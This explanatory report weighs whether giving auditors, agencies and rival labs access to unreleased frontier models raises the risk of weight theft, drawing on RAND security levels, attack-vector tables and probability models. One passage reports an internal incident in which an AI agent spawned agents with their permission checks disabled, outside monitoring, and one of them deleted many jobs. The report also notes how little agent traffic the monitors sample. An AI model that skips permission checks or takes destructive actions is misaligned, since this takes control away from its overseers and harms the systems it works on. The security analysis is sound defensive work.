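# Does wider access to unreleased frontier AI models raise the risk of weight theft and leaks?

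## Unreleased models, their weights and the security objection

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. The companies that build such models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, usually have stronger models in house than the ones they sell. Some researchers want government agencies, independent auditors and even rival laboratories to have access to the in-house models too. Others object on security grounds. Thieves can copy a model like any other file, and each new party with access gives them another place to try.

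### What the weights are

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. A large language model converts text into numbers, combines them with the weights layer by layer, and produces a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Before training, the weights are random and the output is noise. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, over enormous amounts of text, until the output becomes useful. The weights then contain whatever the model has learned to do, and the program that runs them is small by comparison.

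A thief who copies a model's weights has nearly everything needed to use it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, compares the cost of building a model with the cost of using a stolen one. OpenAI's GPT-4 took thousands of years of chip time and a reported $78 million to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra took nearly $200 million. Both also required training data and improvements in method. A thief would need only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the layout in which the weights fit together. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent for about 750 words. Many employees know the architecture, and a thief might infer it from the weights.

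The saving from theft has since grown. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary on in-house models, put the cost of a frontier training run at close to $1 billion. RAND's lead author pointed out in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that training costs also leave out talent and infrastructure.

Frontier weights fill terabytes, so copying them in bulk is easier to notice than the theft of a document. Once a copy leaks, though, anyone who has it can make unlimited further copies. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model of its day leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

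Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its safeguards. A developer usually trains a public model to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can remove that behavior from the weights. Other safeguards sit outside the weights, including classifiers (separate programs that screen questions and answers), logs, and staff who look for misuse. Whoever runs the model on other machines can leave these out. In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Leicht points out that new owners of models with freely downloadable weights can train out the guardrails and restore dangerous skills that the developer had tried to suppress. A thief could do the same. An unreleased model may have few safeguards to remove, since companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request (Kwon and Casper, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, 2026).

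### What counts as unreleased

An unreleased model is one that its developer uses or tests but has not made generally available. Published definitions of related terms vary. Kwon and Casper use "internal deployment" to mean use exclusively within the developing organisation. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, consider a model internally deployed if it carries out privileged tasks such as AI research or generating training data, even when the public can use it too. A definition by Acharya and Delaney, quoted in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), allows for a few outside experts whom the company has given access. This matters for the question of access because a model that a handful of auditors have seen is still unreleased and still worth stealing.

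AI companies can keep a model in house for months before releasing it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its release. In August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 while holding back another model that had reached gold-medal standard in a leading mathematics competition. In 2026 Anthropic at first restricted Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into software, to its own staff and a few customers. It later added the partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive security programme, according to the forum post *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*.

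Companies delay releasing models because safety testing takes time and because a model that speeds up research is worth more to its owner while competitors lack it. The delay also makes the model a better target for theft. AI Frontiers argues that a state will stay behind if it steals models only after their release, and that it must steal them as soon as they are trained to catch up.

### The case for wider access

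*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research group Forethought, makes the most developed case for wider access. Its premise is that people with similar capabilities can keep one another in check, while a small group with sole access to far better hacking, weapons design or political strategy capabilities might use them to seize power. Forethought expects access to narrow both between companies and inside them. Rising costs will leave fewer developers, and a lead of a few months will matter more once AI speeds up AI research. Many employees inside these companies now use the strongest models because their work requires it. If AI systems replace those employees, executives may be the only people left with access, and they could demand it on grounds of security or productivity. Forethought therefore wants companies to share dangerous capabilities with several trusted parties, including auditors,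 government safety institutes and representatives of both the executive and the legislature, and more than one party to monitor their use. It would not, however, share military capabilities widely, and it would give hacking capabilities first to the people who secure critical systems.

A second argument for wider access is that outsiders need to be able to check unreleased models. Kwon and Casper argue that a public product leaves traces in user reports, press coverage and independent research, whereas regulators cannot reliably find out which internal systems exist or what they can do. Forethought adds that leaders could conceal how good their models are, and that auditors with weaker AI than the company's own might miss a loyalty that someone had secretly trained into a model. In one case of outside scrutiny cited by Charnock and colleagues, a researcher from the evaluation group METR spent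 three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Much of what Charnock and colleagues ask for is information, such as test scores and the number of staff with access, which a company can supply without giving outsiders access to the model. But according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside evaluators may need to examine a model's internals to answer high-stakes questions.

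### The security objection

The US government has already begun to restrict access. According to Leicht, in 2026 it stopped Anthropic from admitting more organisations to Project Glasswing and told OpenAI to delay a series of models. Leicht expects security officials to ask how a company can be sure that nobody will steal a model from a poorly protected data centre, and to be dissatisfied with the honest answer, which is a probability. Their objection runs as follows.

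1. Outsiders cannot check an unreleased model, or share in its capabilities, without access to it. (See *What agencies, rival labs and auditors each need and expose*.)
2. Every grant of access adds people, machines and connections through which an attacker could get in. Together these make up the attack surface. (See *How exposed the weights are before any outsider is let in* and *How much risk one more party adds*.)
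3. Attackers can compromise each of these additions. (See *Stolen logins, contractors and faulty test environments* and *How remote inference can be secured*.)
4. Nobody can undo a theft. (See *Giving another party a copy of the weights* and *What can be copied through a model's answers*.)
5. Access should therefore stay narrow. (See *Whether security against states would narrow access again*.)

RAND's catalogue of 38 ways to steal weights supports the middle of this argument. The list includes extra copies with weaker protection, vendors who hold sensitive information, and access the organisation has approved. One poorly protected copy is enough to defeat an otherwise thorough defence. RAND's experts disagreed about the conclusion. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls drastically, for instance to the low tens. Others thought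 such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND observed that the dispute matters much less if people work with the model through interfaces that make copying difficult.

The numbered steps also leave out a comparison that the conclusion needs. Employees, suppliers and machines already expose the weights, so the relevant risk is the one that a further party would add. That added risk, even if it is real, could be worth taking to reduce the danger that Forethought describes, of leaving a few insiders unchecked.

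### Stolen weights, unauthorised use and leaked know-how

Nobody can undo the theft of a model's weights. Whoever took them can run the model indefinitely, retrain it and pass it on without the developer seeing any of it.

Unauthorised use means querying the model without permission, while the weights stay where they are. A stolen password or carelessness can be enough. According to AI Frontiers, a staffer at the US government's Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models of Elon Musk's company xAI in July 2025. The host can end the intruder's access by cancelling the login and, if it has kept logs, can see what the intruder asked. But it cannot take back the answers, so an intruder who has learned of a flaw in a bank's software still knows about it after losing access. With enough answers, an intruder may also try distillation, which means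 training another model on the stronger model's outputs. Part of the capability would then be permanently outside the host's control.

Know-how can leak even when the weights are secure. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, examined how to protect algorithmic insights, the methods and design knowledge behind a model. A company can gather its weights in one place and guard them, but its insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a stranger can pick some of them up from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how its researchers design models, without needing access to the weights. How much outside access adds to this risk depends on the kind of access. An auditor who types questions into a model learns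 little about how it was built, while an engineer from a rival laboratory who spends a week with the people who trained it could learn a good deal.

### Weight transfer and remote inference

One of the two basic ways a company can give an outside party access is weight transfer, in which it places a copy of the weights on systems that the other party runs. A government agency, for example, might load the model onto computers in its own secure building. The agency can then work without the company watching, which may matter if its tests involve state secrets. But there are now two copies to protect, the company controls only one, and the security of the weights depends on whichever site has the weaker defences. The recipient also needs to know the model's architecture to run it, so the company has to share some technical knowledge along with the weights.

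In remote inference, the weights stay on machines belonging to the developer or to a host such as a cloud company. "Inference" means running a trained model to get an answer. The outside party sends questions over a network and receives the answers, as ordinary chatbot customers do. The host can log every query, limit the number of queries and shut off the connection. RAND noted that most uses of a model do not require free access to read the weights, so an interface that resists copying can protect them without too great a burden.

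Outsiders can have three levels of access to a model. Black-box access provides only the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal data or the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). White-box access includes the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer) and the gradients (which show how a small change in each weight would alter the result). An auditor could in principle have white-box access on the developer's premises, without any transfer of the weights. By January 2026 no external evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

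### The RAND scale

The security of either arrangement depends on who might attack it. RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, among others, and drew up five security levels for protecting weights. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers that the level should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
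| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in the few operations to which they give top priority |

The levels describe types of attacker and don't estimate the yearly probability of theft. RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart the attackers in question. For SL5, which it considered out of reach in 2024, RAND requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system thwarts most of the attackers at that level. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about each higher level.

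For outside access, the most important line in the table is between SL2 and SL3. An insider is a person with legitimate access who steals, leaks, or helps a thief under pressure or by mistake, so an auditor or official with a working login can be an insider just as an employee can. Google aligned its Gemini 2.5 model with SL2 in 2025. That level does not cover insiders, and RAND named them among the biggest risks to a system at SL2.

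## How exposed the weights are before any outsider is let in

A company that shares its unreleased models with nobody still has employees, suppliers, software and buildings, and an attacker can try to reach the weights through any of them. RAND considered five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research, the company's internal use, use by the public, and the premises of another organisation that runs the model. Only the last involves handing over a copy of the weights.

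RAND's 38 attack vectors are ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them somewhere, though not necessarily against an AI company. RAND looked for a successful real-world use of each one. When it found no public evidence, it generally kept the vector only if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified that such attacks had happened in secret.

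### RAND's nine categories of attack

The table gives one example from each of RAND's categories. The last column shows whether an attack depends on an insider or on another organisation, such as a supplier.

| Category | Number of vectors | Example | Does it need an insider or another organisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a known flaw in software that the company has not updated | No |
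| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Logging in with a password that someone has left exposed | Only if the attacker tricks someone into helping |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Finding an error in the program that checks who may log in | Only for deliberate backdoors in products or standards |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a storage system that someone has set up wrongly | No |
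| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Sending a prompt that makes the model's host computer run the attacker's code | Only for tampering with machine-learning software before the company installs it |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that equipment gives off | No |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planting a device, such as a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a computer | No |
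| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with equipment that the company buys | Yes, a supplier |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee | Yes, usually an insider |

An attacker could try 27 of the 38 vectors against a company with no outside partners. The other 11 depend on someone inside the company or on another organisation. Eight of those are the supply chain and human intelligence attacks, and three are the exceptions in the table.

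Unreleased models are less exposed than public ones to three of the AI-specific vectors, all of which work by sending the model queries: making its host run unauthorised code, reconstructing the weights from the outputs, and distillation. Anyone with an account can query a public model, but an attacker has to get hold of a login to query an unreleased one. Remote inference for outsiders would create more of these logins.

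The number of vectors in a category does not show how much risk it carries. A company might face thousands of attempts to guess passwords and one attempt to bribe an engineer, yet only the bribe might work. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, and insiders can help with attacks in many of the nine categories. An employee who wants to steal the weights may know of an unfixed flaw or a forgotten copy.

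RAND also asked its experts to rate, on a scale of 1 to 5, how feasible each vector was for five types of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Each score represented the rough likelihood that one operation could carry out that vector against an average technology company with only basic security. The experts counted an attack as a success if it helped the attacker towards the weights, even if several steps remained, so a high score does not mean that the attacker would probably get them. Because each score covers a single operation, a low one is less reassuring if many attackers try. Eight vectors were likely out of reach for amateurs, criminals and insiders but feasible for state-backed groups.

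The experts agreed fairly closely about ordinary hacking. They disagreed widely about physical break-ins, supply chains and human intelligence, and most were very unsure how feasible the AI-specific attacks were. Giving an outside auditor or agency access mainly adds people, offices and connections, so it would affect some of the categories the experts disagreed about most.

States can use the same methods as criminals but have far greater resources. RAND cites a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and remarks by the FBI director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. States can also reuse their tools. A way into a common web browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has one pays much less for its next attack. Heavy spending on defence does not guarantee safety, since US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft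 have all suffered severe breaches.

RAND warned that its estimates might understate the threat, because capable attackers probably know methods that the experts do not. Its analysis also mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. A company would find it much harder to protect its weights from its own government if the intelligence services were willing to use state power against the company.

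### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level that should stop criminal groups but not hackers working for a capable government. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) says the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither had fully reached SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) also quotes Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA). She said AI companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to".

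Reaching SL3 takes considerable work. In RAND's benchmark for that level, staff can work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and the company tightly controls who may use that software, for instance by requiring approval from more than one person. The company also runs a programme against insider threats and monitors its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. It hires an elite outside team to attack its systems, and it keeps two independent layers of security in case one fails.

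A company just below SL3 could be missing any of these measures, and some would matter more than others for outside access. A thief with an auditor's stolen login might be able to take the whole model if the software around the weights allows copying, but otherwise might get only answers to questions. A missed search for hidden microphones would make less difference to what the thief could get.

Reuters could not independently verify the Financial Times story, and Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. That is a reasonable objection to a precise rating, because reviewers without access cannot see whether a company enforces its own rules. They may miss both defences and gaps, so the true level could be higher or lower. But Anthropic reached the same conclusion as the reviews about the most capable states in its own risk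 report, published in August. Its objection therefore applies mainly to how well it could stop criminals and insiders.

The story appeared two days after the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. Mehta reports that, according to US officials, OpenAI and Anthropic had both developed software that could break some of the standards protecting financial systems, communications and national security information. Such discoveries give spies another reason to break into an AI company.

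### What Anthropic's protections cover

Anthropic's August report covers February to July 2026. The company's protections for the weights follow a standard it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which is separate from RAND's SL3. In the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the security blogger Faisal writes that Anthropic designed the protections to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. He writes that Anthropic describes two other kinds of attacker as "out of scope": sophisticated insiders, and states that combine several previously unknown flaws in one attack. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet protect against these attackers, and that it is investing heavily to do so.

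Anthropic's standard doesn't require protection against sophisticated insiders, while RAND's SL3 should stop disloyal employees, so a company could meet Anthropic's standard and still fall short of RAND's. How far short depends on what "sophisticated" means. The word might cover only a trained spy who has joined the staff, or it might also cover any engineer with unusual access or a technician at a cloud company that runs the models. Anthropic's standard therefore might or might not require protection against an outside auditor who could examine the model's internals.

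Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that Anthropic still takes only ASL-3 precautions although its models have become much more valuable to thieves. He singles out a model that the August report disclosed as Model 2, and says its theft would be "extremely bad". He also cites Anthropic's recommended standard for the whole industry, that weight theft should not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe even if malicious insiders have high levels of access. Anthropic says it does not yet protect against the most sophisticated of these insiders.

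Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights. Egress limits cap how much data can leave the systems that hold them, which makes it harder to copy terabytes quickly. Two people have to approve access to the weights, so an employee acting alone would have to get around the rule or deceive a colleague. Other controls allow only approved programs to run and reject sensitive operations from unapproved locations. People with powerful cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen session. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version of the report without identifying the six, so readers cannot tell which controls have known weaknesses.

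Anthropic expects the weights to become harder to protect, for reasons unrelated to auditors or government agencies. Its attack surface grows as it starts using new computers at several providers, some with better security than others. Models are improving faster than defences, which helps attackers. Anthropic is also checking customers' identities more strictly and obstructing distillation, which makes it harder to get at its models' capabilities without stealing the weights, so theft becomes more attractive by comparison. Even a company that refused all outside access could therefore see its risk increase from year to year.

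The company's own AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, are another source of exposure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes weight security among the measures that could block harmful actions by its models inside the company. In one incident, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused it to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and Anthropic's automated monitoring did not cover any of them. One of these agents deleted many computing jobs, and staff discovered the problem only because of the damage.

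Anthropic believes that the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping their permission checks. Its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of its most sensitive computers, and it often examines only a sample of the agents' actions. One monitor checked 25% of the more consequential actions by common coding agents and 0.2% of some other internal traffic, according to the commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. A disloyal employee might be able to exploit the same gaps.

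### Break-ins and espionage

In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, used Anthropic's Claude to help them break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). Companies use such programmes to find flaws before criminals do, and RAND recommends them from SL2 upwards.

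The break-in is still worrying evidence about baseline security. Three people at a small firm managed it with far fewer resources than an intelligence agency has, and a hostile group with the same tools might have got in too. It is weaker evidence about the security of the weights themselves, because at the higher security levels RAND expects a company to put further barriers between its ordinary systems and its weights. A hacker who gets past the first defences may still be far from getting a copy of the model.

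AI companies also depend on many people they do not employ. Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 people at outside vendors, vetted only by those vendors, exchanged messages with Anthropic's models to provide feedback. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few vendor contractors had used models including Mythos Preview without authorisation, though they took no weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A team of auditors would be far smaller than this workforce, but it might need much deeper access to the model than a contractor who rates answers.

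Spies have shown an interest in the staff and offices of technology companies as well as their networks. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation into the problem. Recent cases include a bug in an OpenAI meeting room and a Russian charged with stalking employees of the data company Palantir. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices, and in August 2025 it put an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years in charge of corporate security. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff.

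Some would-be insiders try to get hired. In a filing with the US financial regulator before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more of them. RAND lists this method as candidate placement. Anthropic also warned that state-backed groups and competitors could pressure employees after they join. A background check at hiring offers little protection against that, because the employee may have been honest at the time.

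These cases show that AI companies are exposed, but they do not show that anyone has stolen the weights of a current frontier model. RAND's count of one or two irreversible leaks dates from 2024 and is too small to give a yearly rate. A lack of public cases would not prove that the weights are safe, either. According to RAND, most of the advanced groups that break into a system go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Weight theft may be especially hard to notice afterward, because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place.

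If the ratings are roughly right, how much another party adds to the risk of theft depends on who is attacking. A capable state may already be able to steal the weights directly from the company. Refusing access to auditors would not stop it, although an easier route through an auditor could save it time or make it less likely to be caught. Criminal groups have more to gain from a partner with weaker security, because OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to keep most of them out at present.

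## How much risk one more party adds

Simple probability can show how much risk each added party brings. Let pᵢ be the probability that party i loses the weights in a given year, so that 1 − pᵢ is the probability that it keeps them. If a theft from one party has no bearing on the others, the probability that they all keep the weights is the product of these terms, and

total risk = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

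where ∏ means "multiply together for every party". One theft is enough to count as a failure.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI companies, so the figures here are only illustrative. Suppose a laboratory has a 10% chance of losing its weights in a year, and it gives copies to five partners who each have a 1% chance of losing theirs. The probability that all six keep the weights is 0.9 × 0.99⁵, or 85.6%, so the total risk is 14.4%, an increase of 4.4 percentage points. Now suppose the five partners can only send queries. A thief who broke into one of them would still have to get from its login to the weights, so each partner might add a risk of 0.05%. The total risk is then 10.2%, an increase of about 0.2 percentage points.

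The same formula shows that a party with risk p, joining an arrangement whose risk is already P, adds (1 − P) × p. The relative increase is much larger when the laboratory's own security is good. If the laboratory's risk were 1% instead of 10%, the five partners with copies would raise the total to 5.9%, almost six times the laboratory's risk alone. Outside copies therefore matter most to a company that has protected its own copy well. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is yet in that position against the most capable states, because both are at or just below SL3.

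Small yearly risks also add up. The political scientist Scott Sagan says in Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds* (2017) that betrayal by an insider is unlikely on any particular day but likely over a long enough time. Over five years, the laboratory in the example would have a 41% chance of at least one theft on its own, 54% if five partners held copies, and 42% if five partners sent queries. A five-year-old model is worth much less to a thief than a new one, but by then the company will have replaced it with newer models that need the same protection.

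### Attackers who choose their target

Thefts from different parties are unlikely to be independent, because attackers choose their targets. Suppose a laboratory has a 10% chance of losing the weights and a government agency with a copy has a 20% chance. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 28%. That would be about right if a different attacker targeted each party, or if one attacker tried both. But an attacker with the resources for only one campaign would target the agency, because it is easier to steal from, and would succeed 20% of the time.

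| Who can reach the model | Total risk if thefts are independent | Risk from one campaign against the weakest party |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory alone (10%) | 10% | 10% |
| Laboratory and five partners with copies (1% each) | 14.4% | 10% |
| Laboratory and five query-only partners (0.05% each) | 10.2% | 10% |
| Laboratory and an agency with a copy (20%) | 28% | 20% |

In the weakest-link model, overall security is that of the least secure party, so a new partner adds risk only if its security is worse than the laboratory's. A minimum security standard for partners therefore matters more than a limit on their number.

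Real attackers fall between the two models. A large intelligence service can run several campaigns, which brings the risk closer to the independent model's figure. An attacker might misjudge which party is weaker. A poorly protected partner could also attract criminals who had given up on the laboratory, which would increase the number of attempts.

Thefts may also coincide because partners share suppliers and software. Suppose that the five partners with copies all use the same cloud company, and that their entire 1% risk comes from a break-in there. Either all five lose the weights or none does, so the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.99, or 10.9%, instead of 14.4%. The total is lower because, for a given risk to each partner, one event that hits all five is less likely than at least one of five separate events. But sharing can also raise the risk to each partner, because a supplier that serves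 six holders of a frontier model is a more valuable target than a supplier that serves one.

The total risk is at least the largest individual risk and at most the sum of the individual risks, however the thefts are related. That puts it between 10% and 15% for the laboratory and its five partners with copies, and between 20% and 30% for the laboratory and the agency. Whether a partner's risk is 1% or 20% therefore matters more than whether the thefts are independent.

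These limits apply only if each party's risk estimate already includes the effects of the partnership. For example, an attacker who has broken into an auditor's email could use it to deceive the laboratory's staff. That would put the laboratory's own risk above 10%, and the calculation would have to start from the higher figure.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out how much harm each loss would do. Accounting for harm would mean multiplying the probability of each kind of loss by the harm it would cause, then adding the results. The 0.05% for a query-only partner covers only theft of the weights, and the chance that someone misuses the partner's login could be much higher. If that chance were 2% a year for each of five partners, the chance of at least one misuse in a year would be 9.6%. That is close to the laboratory's own 10% risk of theft, but misuse of a login would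 usually do less lasting harm than a theft.

Shorter access also lowers the risk. If the five partners had copies for only three months of the year, and their risk were spread evenly over time, the total would fall from 14.4% to 11.1%. But the company would have to be sure that each partner had deleted every copy and backup at the end, whereas it can withdraw a login without relying on the partner.

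An outside party might also reduce the laboratory's own risk by finding weaknesses. A partner that adds a 1% risk offsets it if its work lowers the laboratory's risk from 10% to 9.1%. Five such partners would have to lower it to 5.4%, which is a lot to expect. Five query-only partners would have to lower it only to about 9.8%, which is plausible if they include people who test security, as METR's researcher did at Anthropic. But nobody has measured how much such tests lower the chance of theft, and a partner that uses the model only for its own work might find no weaknesses.

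The formula also treats each party as a unit, although an office of five people and an agency of five thousand pose very different risks. If everyone at a party has the same small chance q of giving the weights away in a year, the party's risk from its own people is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, where n is the number of people. When this risk is small, it is roughly n × q, so if 1,000 employees of a laboratory already have a given kind of access, 50 outsiders with the same access and the same q add about a twentieth to the risk from people, whatever q is. Estimating the absolute risk requires an estimate of q.

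### How long groups keep secrets

The best-known attempt to estimate such a number comes from research on conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to know whether a faked moon landing or a hidden cure for cancer could have stayed secret. He supposed that each person in the know has the same chance p of exposing the secret in a year, on purpose or by accident. For a group of N people, the probability of exposure within t years is

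L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that had come out. One was PRISM, an NSA internet surveillance programme, for which he counted 30,000 people and six years. Another was the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated (6,700 people and 25 years). The third was misleading forensic work at the FBI (500 people and six years). He assumed that the probability of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, and calculated p from that. His estimates range from about 4 in a million to 245 in a million per person per year. At the lowest rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% risk of exposure, or about 1,250 people for ten years.

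For an outside team of 50, Grimes's range implies a yearly risk of 0.02% to 1.2%. The earlier examples used 0.05% and 1% for partners, and both figures fall within this range. That only weakly supports either figure, because the range is wide enough to include very different guesses.

The estimates could be too high or too low. The philosopher Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used only secrets that came out, which would make p too high because an unknown number never did. Hagen also objects to counting an agency's entire staff when far fewer people may have known the secret, which would make p too low. If only 3,000 people at the NSA had known about PRISM, the estimate from that case would be ten times higher. Grimes acknowledged both problems and argued that his estimates were more likely to be too low, but there is no good way to tell from three very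 different cases.

Another philosopher, M Dentith, objects that the people who exposed the three secrets were not conspirators. Hagen replies that they at least worked inside the institutions concerned. Edward Snowden, who exposed PRISM, was a contractor. For AI companies, this means that more people might leak than have permission to use the model.

Grimes's mathematics also contained an error. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's website, pointed out that when the group shrinks over time, his equations can make the probability that the secret has already been exposed go down, which is impossible. Grimes accepted the point. The error does not affect his results for groups of constant size. In a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, he added up the risk from moment to moment instead.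 When p is small, the corrected risk is close to p times the number of person-years of access. Fifty people with access for three months then carry about the same risk as 12 or 13 people with access for a year, so a company can limit the risk by shortening access as well as by admitting fewer people.

Grimes's range probably suits leaks of know-how better than weight theft, since nobody can accidentally reveal a model's weights in conversation. The people in his three cases were exposing wrongdoing, a reason to speak that an auditor would usually lack. However, no foreign government was offering them money, as one might offer an auditor.

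### Espionage by people with security clearances

Records of American spies are closer to the case of an insider who steals for a foreign state. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017), a study for a US Defense Department research centre, covers 209 known offenders between 1947 and 2015. Sixty-seven of them began in 1990 or later, and 37 of those 67 held a security clearance when they started.

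Calculating a rate requires the number of people with clearances. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) reported just over 4 million at the end of the 2016 fiscal year, down from 5.1 million three years earlier. ClearanceJobs (2021) gives 4.2 million for 2019, of whom 2.9 million had access to classified information. If about 4 million people held clearances throughout the period, 37 offenders in 26 years is one per 2.8 million cleared people per year. If only the 2.9 million with access are counted, the rate is about one per 2 million.

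The population figures may be unreliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that 191 of the 305 clearance statistics it checked for one quarter of 2024 were inaccurate or incomplete. But even if the population figures were off by a factor of two, that error would be small compared with the uncertainty about the number of spies.

Herbig's count includes only known cases, and spies can go undiscovered for decades. Walter Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for 30 years before their arrest in 2009. The count also depends heavily on who qualifies as an offender. The Cato Institute counted 1,485 people convicted of espionage or related offences in the United States between 1990 and 2019, of whom 583 were native-born Americans. The native-born group alone represents more than seven times as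 many people per year as Herbig's 67.

If each person's yearly risk of spying is one in 2.8 million, a team of 50 has a yearly risk of about 0.002%. For espionage alone to bring that team to the 1% in the earlier example, each member would have to be more than 500 times as likely to spy as the average cleared American. Some increase is reasonable, because most people with clearances handle nothing that a foreign service would make a special effort to get, while everyone with access to a frontier model might be a target. Still, a factor of 500 is a lot to attribute to targeting and undiscovered cases. If a vetted partner has a 1% risk, much of it probably comes from its computers and suppliers.

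Vetting the named users doesn't cover everyone who could help a thief. Of the 62 offenders in Herbig's whole collection who had no clearance when they began, 21 worked with an accomplice who had access. Gwendolyn Myers never had a clearance, but she copied out the notes her husband brought home.

For *The Resource Exfiltration Project*, Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues (2019) studied 83 people convicted of taking documents, data or other resources from the Defense Department. Most carried the material out the door, often in a bag. Jaros and colleagues also mention Harold Martin, a contractor accused of taking 50 terabytes over two decades. Fifty terabytes could include a frontier model's weights, so their size does not rule out theft by a patient insider who can copy them onto portable drives.

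Most of the 83 stole for less than two years. Even that may be too long to protect an AI model, since an insider needs to get the weights out only once. In 32 cases, other people had noticed worrying behaviour or a change in behaviour before the arrest. A laboratory can train its own managers to act on such warning signs, but it has to rely on a partner to train theirs.

### Breaches that involve a third party

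Figures on computer break-ins appear to show a much larger danger. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), from the American telecommunications company Verizon, covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. A third party was involved in 48% of them, up from 30% a year earlier. The share was 15% the year before that, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025).

Verizon's 48% is the share of breaches that involved a third party, not the chance that any one third party will cause a breach. Suppose a company has a 10% yearly chance of a breach and 100 suppliers. If 48% of breaches involve a supplier, the suppliers together account for 4.8 percentage points of the risk, or about 0.05 points each. If the company had only two suppliers, the same 48% would mean 2.4 points each. Verizon's figure does not show which case is closer to that of an AI laboratory with a few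 outside auditors.

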